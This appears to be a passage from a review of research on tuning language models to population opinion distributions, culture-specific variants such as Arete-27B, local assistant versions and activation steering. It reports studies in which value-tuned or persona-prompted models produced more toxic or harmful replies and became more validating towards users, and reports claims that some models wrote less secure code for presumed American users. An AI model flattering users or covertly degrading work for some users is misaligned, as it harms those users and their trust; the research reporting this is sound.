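A researcher can also put the distribution itself into the training data. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, gave models a WVS question and a country, and trained them to assign each option the share of people who had chosen it. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

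L = Σₖ pₖ ln(pₖ / qₖ)

In one of their examples, about 15% of people in Andorra were very interested in politics, 29% somewhat, 28% not very and 28% not at all. The table gives the loss for three possible predictions.

| Model's probabilities for the four options | Loss |
|---|---|
| 15%, 29%, 28%, 28% | 0 |
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0.03 |
| 1%, 97%, 1%, 1% | 1.92 |

Training on majority answers would push the model towards the third row, although 71% of Andorrans gave a different answer.

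This loss differs from cross-entropy only by a constant that depends on people's answers, so it has the same optimum as training on every respondent separately. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of training Llama-2-7B on American opinion surveys. Before training, the Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and people's was 0.173. Training on only the most common answer to each question lowered it to 0.163. Repeating each question 100 times, with answers in the same proportions as people's, lowered it to 0.107, and training directly on the share of people who gave each answer lowered it to 0.106. Including all the answers rather than only the most common ones mattered far more than how they were presented, though using the shares takes much less computing.

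Cao and colleagues trained seven models on 46 countries and 150 questions. All seven improved on countries and questions they had not seen. The next table shows the scores for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, calculated as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so 1 is a perfect match. The middle column gives the scores when the prompt named a randomly chosen wrong country.

| Test | Untuned | Tuned, wrong country | Tuned, right country |
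|---|---|---|---|
| New countries (8 in Africa), familiar questions | 0.650 | 0.826 | 0.881 |
| New countries (8 in Africa), new questions | 0.589 | 0.751 | 0.783 |
| Familiar countries, new questions | 0.585 | 0.756 | 0.777 |

The match was clearly worse on new questions than on new countries. The model also improved from 0.617 to 0.767 on a different survey, by the Pew Research Center, for ten of the training countries.

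Cao and colleagues point out that naming the wrong country hurt the tuned models more than the untuned ones, which shows that tuning made the models more sensitive to the country. But the middle column shows that 76% to 89% of the improvement remained when the country was wrong. The models therefore mostly learned how survey answers are usually distributed, and learned less about particular countries.

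Suh and colleagues studied opinion within the United States. Their dataset, *SubPOP*, has 3,362 questions and gives the distribution of answers for 22 groups, each defined by a single attribute such as region, income or religion. Four models trained on it had Wasserstein distances 32% to 46% lower than the best alternative on one set of new questions, and 39% to 42% lower on a survey by another organisation. Predictions for groups left out of the training data, such as age groups, improved about as much as predictions for the others.

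### The differences that are still missing

Training on distributions restores disagreement among people within a country more reliably than differences between groups. Cao and colleagues found that every model's predictions varied less from country to country than people's answers did, both before and after tuning. Tuning slightly increased this variation in the base version of Llama 3 and reduced it in the chat version.

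In Suh and colleagues' results, Llama-2-7B's average distance after tuning was 0.106, still more than three times the 0.031 expected by chance from resampling the same respondents. The distance was largest for small religious groups, at about 0.16 for both Hindus and Muslims, who each made up less than 1% of one typical survey in the dataset. Sampling noise in the survey itself could account for roughly half of that distance. For Orthodox Christians, who were absent from the training data, tuning closed only 30% of the gap between the untuned model's distance and the chance level, compared with an average of 47% for the groups that were included.

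More worryingly, Ma and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B, when trained with a Kullback–Leibler loss, matched national opinion by giving much the same answers for every group. Its divergence from people's answers on familiar questions was only 0.0075, far lower than the 0.068 they reached with their own reward. But a table that gives everybody the national shares, whatever their age or party, scored 0.0071. To test whether the model distinguished between groups, they measured how far each group's answers deviated from the overall answers, then correlated the model's deviations with people's. The correlation was 0.08 for the model trained with the Kullback–Leibler loss, 0.22 for the untuned model and 0.33 for the one trained with their reward.

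Suh and colleagues' model did use the group in the prompt. It predicted the answers of people with a given level of education best when the prompt named that level, and less well when the prompt named a more distant one. The two studies' results may differ because of their training data. Suh and colleagues used 3,229 questions with one attribute per prompt, while Ma and colleagues used 174 questions and up to 12 attributes. Nobody has tested this explanation. Until someone does, a low distance from the national distribution should not count as evidence that a model represents the groups within the nation, and researchers need to report how closely it matches both.

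### Simulating people and advising them

When predicting respondents' views on wife-beating, the survey-tuned Tulu model answered 1 ("never justifiable") for all 1,544 of them. GPT-4o did the same without any survey tuning. That answer was right for 79% of the respondents, but people in several countries were far from unanimous. In Kenya, the mean answer was 3.44 on a scale of 1 to 10, so at least 27% of respondents there must have chosen something other than 1. The share would be that low only if all of them had answered 10.

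Ziaei attributes the uniform answers to preference training, which rewards models for saying what is socially acceptable. That may be right, but 1 was also the most common answer overall. A model with no moral training would give the same answers if it always predicted the most common one, so we can't tell from this question which cause is responsible.

The result is a serious failure in a survey simulator. A health ministry that used the model to plan a campaign against domestic violence would conclude that there was nobody to persuade. But most developers would want the same behaviour in an assistant. If a man in Nairobi asks a chatbot whether he may hit his wife, it should say no, however many Kenyans disagree. A chatbot that drew its answers from the distribution of Kenyan survey responses would answer something other than "never" more than a quarter of the time.

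A model can estimate how opinion is divided even when its own answers don't vary. When Ziaei asked GPT-4o for the probability of each answer to the wife-beating question, answers drawn from those probabilities had a spread ratio of 1.02, compared with 0 when it answered directly. An assistant could use such estimates to tell a researcher how opinion in Kenya is divided, and still give every user the same advice.

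On many other questions, a single answer serves users badly. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% of people favour a higher minimum wage, 20% education and training, 15% a basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. An assistant that recommends the minimum wage 99% of the time hides the views of the other 45%. Drawing an answer at random would be fairer on average, but each user would still see only one view. A reply that sets out the main positions would help more, but a score based on one numbered option per answer cannot credit it.

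Slocum and colleagues changed DPO so that developers can set the variety of answers separately from how close the model stays to the starting model. At one setting, if the starting model has no preference, a 60–40 split among people stays a 60–40 split in the model. In practice, they got the best results between that setting and ordinary DPO. Quality fell when variety was too high, and some of the disagreement in preference data is error. Raters in their data disagreed with one another 37% of the time.

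Developers building a simulator can treat every recorded answer as part of the target, but for an assistant they have to decide which disagreements to reflect, and they can't settle that from survey data. Cao and colleagues say their tuned models are suitable only for predicting how a population would answer a survey. Because they used LoRA, a developer could keep the simulator as a separate adapter and switch it on for questions about what people think, but not when a user wants advice.

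## Models released for a single culture

Researchers built nearly all the tuned models described so far for experiments. Some developers also publicly release *culture-specific variants*, versions of a model tuned to the values or viewpoint of one population. The AI company Nous Research released one, Arete-27B, in November 2026. Its *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) describes the model as a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B with further training "to reinforce Western values". In tests, Arete repeats the Chinese government's account of events far less often than Qwen does, which is a narrower change than reinforcing Western values. Much less is known about the side effects of such variants, and most of the evidence comes from models tuned to the values of individuals.

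### How Nous Research tested the model

Nous Research chose Qwen3.8-27B because it was the most capable model that people could run on their own machines, and because it often refused or deflected sensitive questions or gave the Chinese Communist Party's version. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* also reports that Qwen avoids topics such as Tiananmen Square. But when Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, put hundreds of politically sensitive questions to Chinese, American and other models, some of the Chinese ones openly criticised the Chinese government. GLM-5.3 Flash, for example, began its answer with "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights.

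PyTorchKR's *Arete-27B* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, describes an 803-question test for Arete. The questions cover seven areas: freedom of expression, state ideology, the state and the free market, education, privacy and surveillance, democracy, and the environment. Each question comes with two to four facts from a source document, such as a law, a news story or a research report. The sources are 405 web pages. The test has 564 questions that ask for a documented fact, 222 that test whether a model accepts the official interpretation of a documented event, and 17 that are worded to rule out an evasive answer.

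A judge model, Grok 4.7 from xAI, marks each fact as stated, missed or contradicted, without being told which model wrote the answer. These marks determine the *fact score*. On a question with four facts, an answer gets 5 points for stating all four, 4 for three, 2 for two, 1 for one and 0 for none. An answer that contradicts any fact scores 0, even if it states the other three.

A separate *propaganda score* runs from 0 to 2. An answer gets 0 if it neither replaces facts with the official account nor endorses the state's conduct, 1 if it states the facts but also endorses the official account or presents it as equally valid, and 2 if the official account replaces the facts. Describing the Party's position and attributing it to the Party doesn't raise the score. The judge must quote the offending phrase to give any score above 0. Nous Research developed these rules on 25 questions that its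 staff also graded by hand, and revised them three times where the judge's grades differed from the staff's.

### Training and results

The training method was ordinary supervised fine-tuning on answers from another model, the *teacher*. Razzaq (2026) reports in *Nous Research Releases Arete-27B* that Nous Research wanted a teacher with open weights because closed models' terms of use restrict training on their answers. Nous Research rejected Nemotron 3 Ultra for its uneven record on China and chose Inkling, from Thinking Machines Lab.

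Inkling answered 34,878 questions on the seven areas, and Nous Research accepted 29,236 of the answers. After removing training questions that overlapped with the test, Nous Research trained Qwen on the data twice, for a total of about 52.8 million tokens (words or parts of words). The training adjusted all of Qwen's language weights, whereas most of the studies above trained LoRA adapters. The table shows the results for Arete and some of the models Nous Research compared it with.

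| Model | Developer | Fact score (0 to 5) | Answers adopting the Chinese state's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Alibaba | 2.32 | 22% |
| Arete-27B | Nous Research | 2.98 | 0.9% |
| Inkling (teacher) | Thinking Machines Lab | 3.96 | 0.3% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | Meta | 3.02 | 0.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google | 2.58 | 0.5% |
| GLM 5.3 | Z.ai | 3.10 | 15% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 2.39 | 16% |

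The first two models answered at a temperature of 0 and the others at 0.6. At 0.6, Qwen's fact score is 2.24 and Arete's is 2.88, so the improvement is about the same. The largest change was on freedom of expression, where the share of answers that gave the official account fell from 60% to 1%. On two tests of the model's ability to work as an agent, one score fell from 65.8% to 65.6% and the other rose from 67% to 70%.

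Arete now adopts the official account almost as rarely as its teacher, but it closed only about 40% of the gap in fact scores. By Razzaq's figures, 359 of the 803 answers had a fact score of 0 before training, and 216 did afterwards. The average nonzero score was about 4.2 before and 4.1 after, so the whole gain came from questions on which Qwen had given none of the facts or contradicted one. Only about seven of Arete's answers adopt the official account, so most of the remaining zeros must have other causes, such as missing knowledge. Gemma's low fact score also suggests that a model can do poorly on these questions without leaning towards Beijing.

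PyTorchKR points out that all the questions in the training data and the test were in English. Nobody has published results for Chinese, and Qwen may have learned the official account from different texts in that language.

### What the label leaves out

PyTorchKR also notes that the test covers whether a model states documented facts and whether it adopts the Chinese government's account. Neither measures Western values. To support the label, Nous Research would have to compare the model's answers before and after training with those of people in Western countries. Qwen's answers may well have been close to theirs already, since in the study by Haslett and colleagues described earlier, ten Chinese models all answered moral questions more like Americans than like Chinese people. A model can match a government's account of its record without matching what its citizens value.

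The test doesn't cover disagreement among Westerners either. Americans, for instance, are divided over how important God is in their lives, and a model for "Western values" would have to reflect both sides or choose between them. Westerners also disagree about the state's role in the economy, one of the test's seven areas, but there the test checks a model's answers about China, not which of the many Western positions on markets they support.

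Neither score measures stereotypes about Chinese people or overly kind accounts of Western governments. Training on thousands of answers about censorship and surveillance in China could make a model's answers about anything Chinese more distrustful. There is no evidence that this happened to Arete, but a low propaganda score can't rule it out.

### The case for many viewpoints

Nous Research argues for such models because it believes the leading AI companies share a remarkably similar worldview and have all shown political bias. People increasingly leave fact-finding and judgments to AI agents. If the agents all have the same blind spots, they will "fail in a correlated way", and a second opinion won't reveal the mistake. Open weights reduce this risk because other companies can change a model's viewpoint after its release. Nous Research therefore wants laboratories and researchers to keep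 making models that fit their own values, and thanks companies like Alibaba for the raw material.

It adds that a model's viewpoint can affect work unrelated to politics, citing reports in which Chinese models wrote less secure code when the prompt suggested they were working for an American organisation. PyTorchKR advises some caution about the two sources. One report is from a consultancy, Booz Allen Hamilton, and recommends banning untrusted models from American government use. The other is from Hirundo, which sells a method for removing such tendencies.

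There is some support for the premise that existing models are similar. Xu, Zhang and colleagues found that even the best assignment of existing models to countries was hardly more diverse than the best single model. But Arete is an odd example of the remedy, because Nous Research took a model that differed from American and European ones on these questions and trained it on an American model's answers until it gave the official Chinese account about as rarely as those models do. That is an improvement if the official account is false, but it leaves one fewer distinct viewpoint. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (Arora, Schluter and colleagues, 2026) warns more generally that training data written by a model can pass on that model's values and make models more alike.

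A developer can build on a Chinese base model without making a Western variant. Nous Research's *Hermes 4.3* is built on a ByteDance model and is described as "aligned to you" and broadly neutral. The two releases imply different views on whether the user or the developer should choose a model's values.

### Local versions of a general assistant

OpenAI instead makes local versions of one global model, within fixed limits. Its *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) sets out those limits, most of which come from the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's first trial is a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that uses the local curriculum and teaching methods. The programme behind the trial, OpenAI for Countries, aimed for ten projects with countries or regions in its first phase.

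| Aspect of the assistant | What a local version may do |
|---|---|
| Language and tone | Change them |
| Substance and balance of facts | Leave them as they are |
| Content that local law forbids | Omit it, if each affected reply states what kind of information is missing and why |
| Added information | Include it, if the reply identifies it as an addition |
| Safety-critical information | Keep it easily accessible |
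| Help with persecution, mass surveillance or large-scale manipulation | Never give it, in any country |

Under these rules, a version for a country that censors its history could leave out a massacre but not deny it, and would have to tell the user that it had left something out. Under Nous Research's scoring, the omission would still lower the fact score, but the propaganda score would stay at 0.

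The rules on facts and disclosure apply to products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT, so they may not cover a service that a government builds on OpenAI's models. The last row applies everywhere.

The rules are least clear about values. OpenAI wants local versions to reflect "cultural norms and values", and allows changes to language and tone but not to facts. Much of the advice people ask for involves more than tone but can't be settled by facts, such as whether a 25-year-old should turn down a job abroad to stay near her parents. OpenAI gives no example of a norm that a local version may adopt, and doesn't explain whose view would count if people in the country disagree.

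### Harms of tuning to a value profile

Changing a model's values may also change how it handles harmful requests. Choi, Lee and colleagues tested this with Llama-2 7B, a 2023 model, in *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs* (2025). They used psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include tradition, security, power, hedonism (pleasure for oneself) and universalism (tolerance and protection for all people and nature). A profile rates the importance of each value from 1 to 6.

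Researchers trained a separate model for each of 154 value profiles. Fourteen were extreme, with a 6 for one value or one group of related values and a 1 for all the others. The other 140 came from respondents to the European Social Survey, the ten who most resembled each extreme profile. They used LoRA to train each model first to produce arguments on social issues that fit its profile, then to state how far it agreed with value-related statements. The tuned models' answers to a values questionnaire were closer to their profiles than those of an untuned model with the profile in its prompt.

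Choi and colleagues then had the models complete unfinished sentences. Some of these sentences were likely to prompt toxic text. Others described people in unflattering terms, such as a "dumb grandpa", and a program checked whether the model's continuation was negative about them.

| Training data | Toxic text, % | Negative about the people described, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0 | 7.6 |
| None, with the value profile in the prompt | 17.7 | 16.3 |
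| General instructions (Alpaca) | 4.9 | 15.9 |
| Grammar correction | 5.2 | 11.7 |
| Summaries of conversations | 17.6 | 22.4 |
| Value profiles (average of 154 models) | 30.9 | 18.5 |

Toxic text nearly doubled, and no other training data had that effect. Only five of the more than 8,000 training arguments scored above 50% on a measure of toxicity, so toxic training text is not an obvious cause. Giving the untuned model a value profile in the prompt barely changed the figure, so values alone don't explain the rise either. The training texts are arguments about contentious issues, which may have taught the model a more combative style. Training a model on the same arguments without matching them to a profile would test this, but the comparison doesn't include one.

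Every kind of fine-tuning increased negative text about people, and fine-tuning on summaries of conversations increased it more than fine-tuning on value profiles did. The increase is therefore weaker evidence about values.

In the second part of the study, the models received openly harmful requests, and GPT-4o graded their replies. Choi and colleagues then checked whether the harmfulness of replies in each category was linked to the weight a profile gave each value. Models with a high weight on hedonism gave more harmful replies about sexual content, child abuse and physical harm. Those with a high weight on power gave more harmful replies about hate speech and discrimination, but less harmful ones about deception, violence and terrorism. Those with a high weight on achievement gave less harmful replies about hate speech.

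Choi and colleagues suggest that a model tuned to a person's values behaves like such a person. They cite psychological studies in which people who value hedonism were more likely to reject legal norms, and people who value power were more accepting of violence. This explanation fits some of the links but fits others poorly. Deception and illegal political campaigning were most strongly linked to universalism, which psychologists associate with less violence in people. Models that value power had low rates of violence, which Choi and colleagues attribute to the training data, where arguments based on power often call for preventing violence. Almost any pattern can be explained by appealing to either psychology or the training texts, so the study is more convincing evidence that profiles matter than of why they do.

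It also doesn't show that tuning made the models more willing to help with harmful requests overall. In the three categories with the strongest links, Choi and colleagues compared untuned Llama-2 with the tuned models that gave the most weight to the linked value. On a scale where 5 is the most harmful, the tuned models scored slightly lower in all three: 4.10 against 4.31 for adult content, 3.43 against 3.51 for deception and 3.50 against 3.94 for political campaigning.

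The tested remedy, a prompt telling the model to disregard the value linked to the risk, lowered the tuned models' scores to 2.45, 2.69 and 2.65, more than an ordinary instruction to be safe did. On three newer models without value tuning, the ordinary instruction usually worked better. The remedy also requires a developer to know in advance which value is risky for which request, and to switch off part of the value profile that the tuning was meant to produce.

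Later work is less alarming. Arora and colleagues tuned eight models to each of 15 traits, including honesty, empathy, creativity and deception, using DPO on existing preference data. When the trait was also named in the prompt, models tuned for honesty, empathy or respect for the law refused more harmful requests than before. Those tuned for deception or violence refused fewer, and tuning for creativity lowered refusals the most. Tuning for any of the traits made the models more validating towards users, which could make them more inclined to flatter. The traits differ from Schwartz's values, so the two studies don't directly conflict, but together they suggest that the effect on safety depends on the value and has to be tested each time.

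Tuning a model to a country's survey answers might also change its behaviour in ways that no survey question would detect. Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, found that training on survey-style value ratings changed models' behaviour outside the survey, by amounts that depended strongly on the model and the value.

There is little direct evidence of culturally tuned models producing stereotyped text. The closest figures are Choi and colleagues' rates of negative text, but these come from models tuned to individuals' values. For models tuned to a country, there are mainly isolated examples. A model with a Saudi soft prompt claimed descent from the Prophet Muhammad, and CAReDiO's South Korean model recommended spicy rice cakes to someone with a difficult boss. These examples show that tuned models can produce stereotypes, but not how often they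 do or whether the untuned models would have done better.

### How a variant could entrench a stereotype

One worry is that a model released for a single culture might present the majority's view as the view of the whole culture. Members of that culture would use it every day and hear the same view repeatedly. Their writing and the model's replies would then end up in the next model's training data, which would contain even less disagreement. The evidence is much stronger for some of these steps than for others.

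| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Tuning presents one view as the culture's | Good for some methods. The flattening described in earlier sections is an example, although training on full distributions of answers avoids much of it |
| Users adopt the view they keep hearing | Indirect. Arora and colleagues cite work in which models influenced people's opinions, but it did not follow the users of a national variant |
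| A model's replies shape the next model | Good where developers train on them deliberately, as with Arete and Inkling. Weak for text that spreads on its own |
| The cycle repeats and opinion narrows | None from national variants |

Christian Daily International's *China's propaganda is already shaping what AI tells the world* reports that major chatbots gave more favourable answers about Beijing's leadership when asked in Chinese, and links pro-Beijing bias in American models to datasets exported from China. But large amounts of ordinary Chinese web text would have the same effect, so this is weak support for the third step, in which text spreads on its own.

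A small calculation shows which step matters most. Suppose 60% of people in Velmar, the invented country from an earlier section, think that adult children should live near their parents, and a variant for Velmar expresses this view in 95% of its replies on the subject. If those replies make up a tenth of the next model's training text and people write the rest, the view's share of the text is

0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 95% = 63.5%

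If people keep their opinions, the distortion remains small, with the share staying at 63.5% in every later round. But if people come to hold each view as often as they read it, the share rises every round, reaching 74% after five rounds and 83% after ten. The cycle therefore depends on the second step, and the evidence for that step is only indirect. Researchers could test it by giving people in one country either a national variant or a general model for several months, and asking them before and after what they think and what they believe others think.

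There are also reasons to expect less harm. People read and hear much that no model wrote, and most can use more than one chatbot. A general model has its own bias, usually towards Western views, so without a Nigerian variant, Nigerians would still be using a biased assistant. However, a national label may give a variant's mistakes more authority. A Nigerian can more easily dismiss an odd remark about family life from an American chatbot than from one sold as Nigerian.

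### Steering one model at the time of use

The alternative to a separate variant is to adjust a single model when someone uses it. *Model vs. User* (2026) argues that fine-tuning fixes a value profile during training and leaves little room for people whose values differ from it. The simplest adjustment is a prompt. In Arora and colleagues' experiments with a finished Mistral model, the intended trait appeared in 2.8% of replies without adjustment, 4.5% after fine-tuning, 42.9% with a prompt and 48.8% with both.

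Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, adjusted the model's internal activity instead. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks this activity down into thousands of features, many of which respond to one recognisable subject. One feature, for instance, responds to olives and olive oil and is active in text about Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey. The method has four steps:

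1. The model reads 4,334 statements about 22 countries. About half come from an existing collection and GPT-4.1 wrote the others.
2. A program selects the features whose activity gives the most information about which country a statement describes.
3. For each country, it averages the activity of these features and subtracts the average for all the other countries. The result is translated into a direction v in the model's own internal activity.
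4. While the model writes, the program replaces the activity h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. The weights stay the same.

The test consisted of creative writing tasks, and two language models judged the replies. When the prompt didn't mention a country, 60% of Gemma-2-9B's replies were closest to the United States or the United Kingdom. The next table compares steered replies with replies to a prompt in which the user said "I am from" the country. "More faithful" means that a reply reflects the target culture better, and "rarer" means that its cultural content is less well known. The remaining comparisons were ties.

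| Method compared with naming the country | More faithful: won / lost | Rarer: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steering, country not named | 48% / 24% | 53% / 17% |
| Steering, country named | 55% / not given | 59% / not given |

Steering thus brought out knowledge in the model that naming the country in a prompt did not. Results varied by country. For Thailand, steering without naming the country won 19 of 25 comparisons for faithfulness and lost 3. For Egypt, it won 5 and lost 11, but steering while also naming the country won 13 and lost 5.

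These results probably overstate somewhat how well the method works. For each country, Khanuja and colleagues chose the weakest steering that scored higher than the prompt. If they used the same writing tasks for this choice, they partly selected for the wins they then counted. Nobody from the 22 countries judged the texts.

Steering alone doesn't prevent stereotypes either. The third step subtracts whatever a country shares with others, so the direction points towards what is distinctive, much as CAReDiO selects distinctive training examples. But a story about a family in Bangkok should consist mostly of things that families everywhere do. Khanuja and colleagues warn that steering too strongly could produce caricatures, but they measured faithfulness and rarity, and a caricature might score well on both. Their tests used creative writing, so the results don't show whether steering would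 bring a model's opinions closer to a population's or preserve the disagreement within it.

Adjusting a model at the time of use does not make it safe either. *When Personas Become Harmful* (2026) reports that prompts with value-based personas led even GPT-4o-mini to produce harmful text. Training on UNESCO's principles of global citizenship reduced the harm while the models still mostly matched their personas. A single model may therefore need some values that no prompt can override, similar to the limits OpenAI sets on local versions.

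Mistakes are easier to undo with steering. A developer can lower α for one country without retraining the model or affecting users elsewhere, and could let users set α themselves. With a variant like Arete, whose training changed all the language weights, the user can only accept the viewpoint, try to prompt around it or choose another model.
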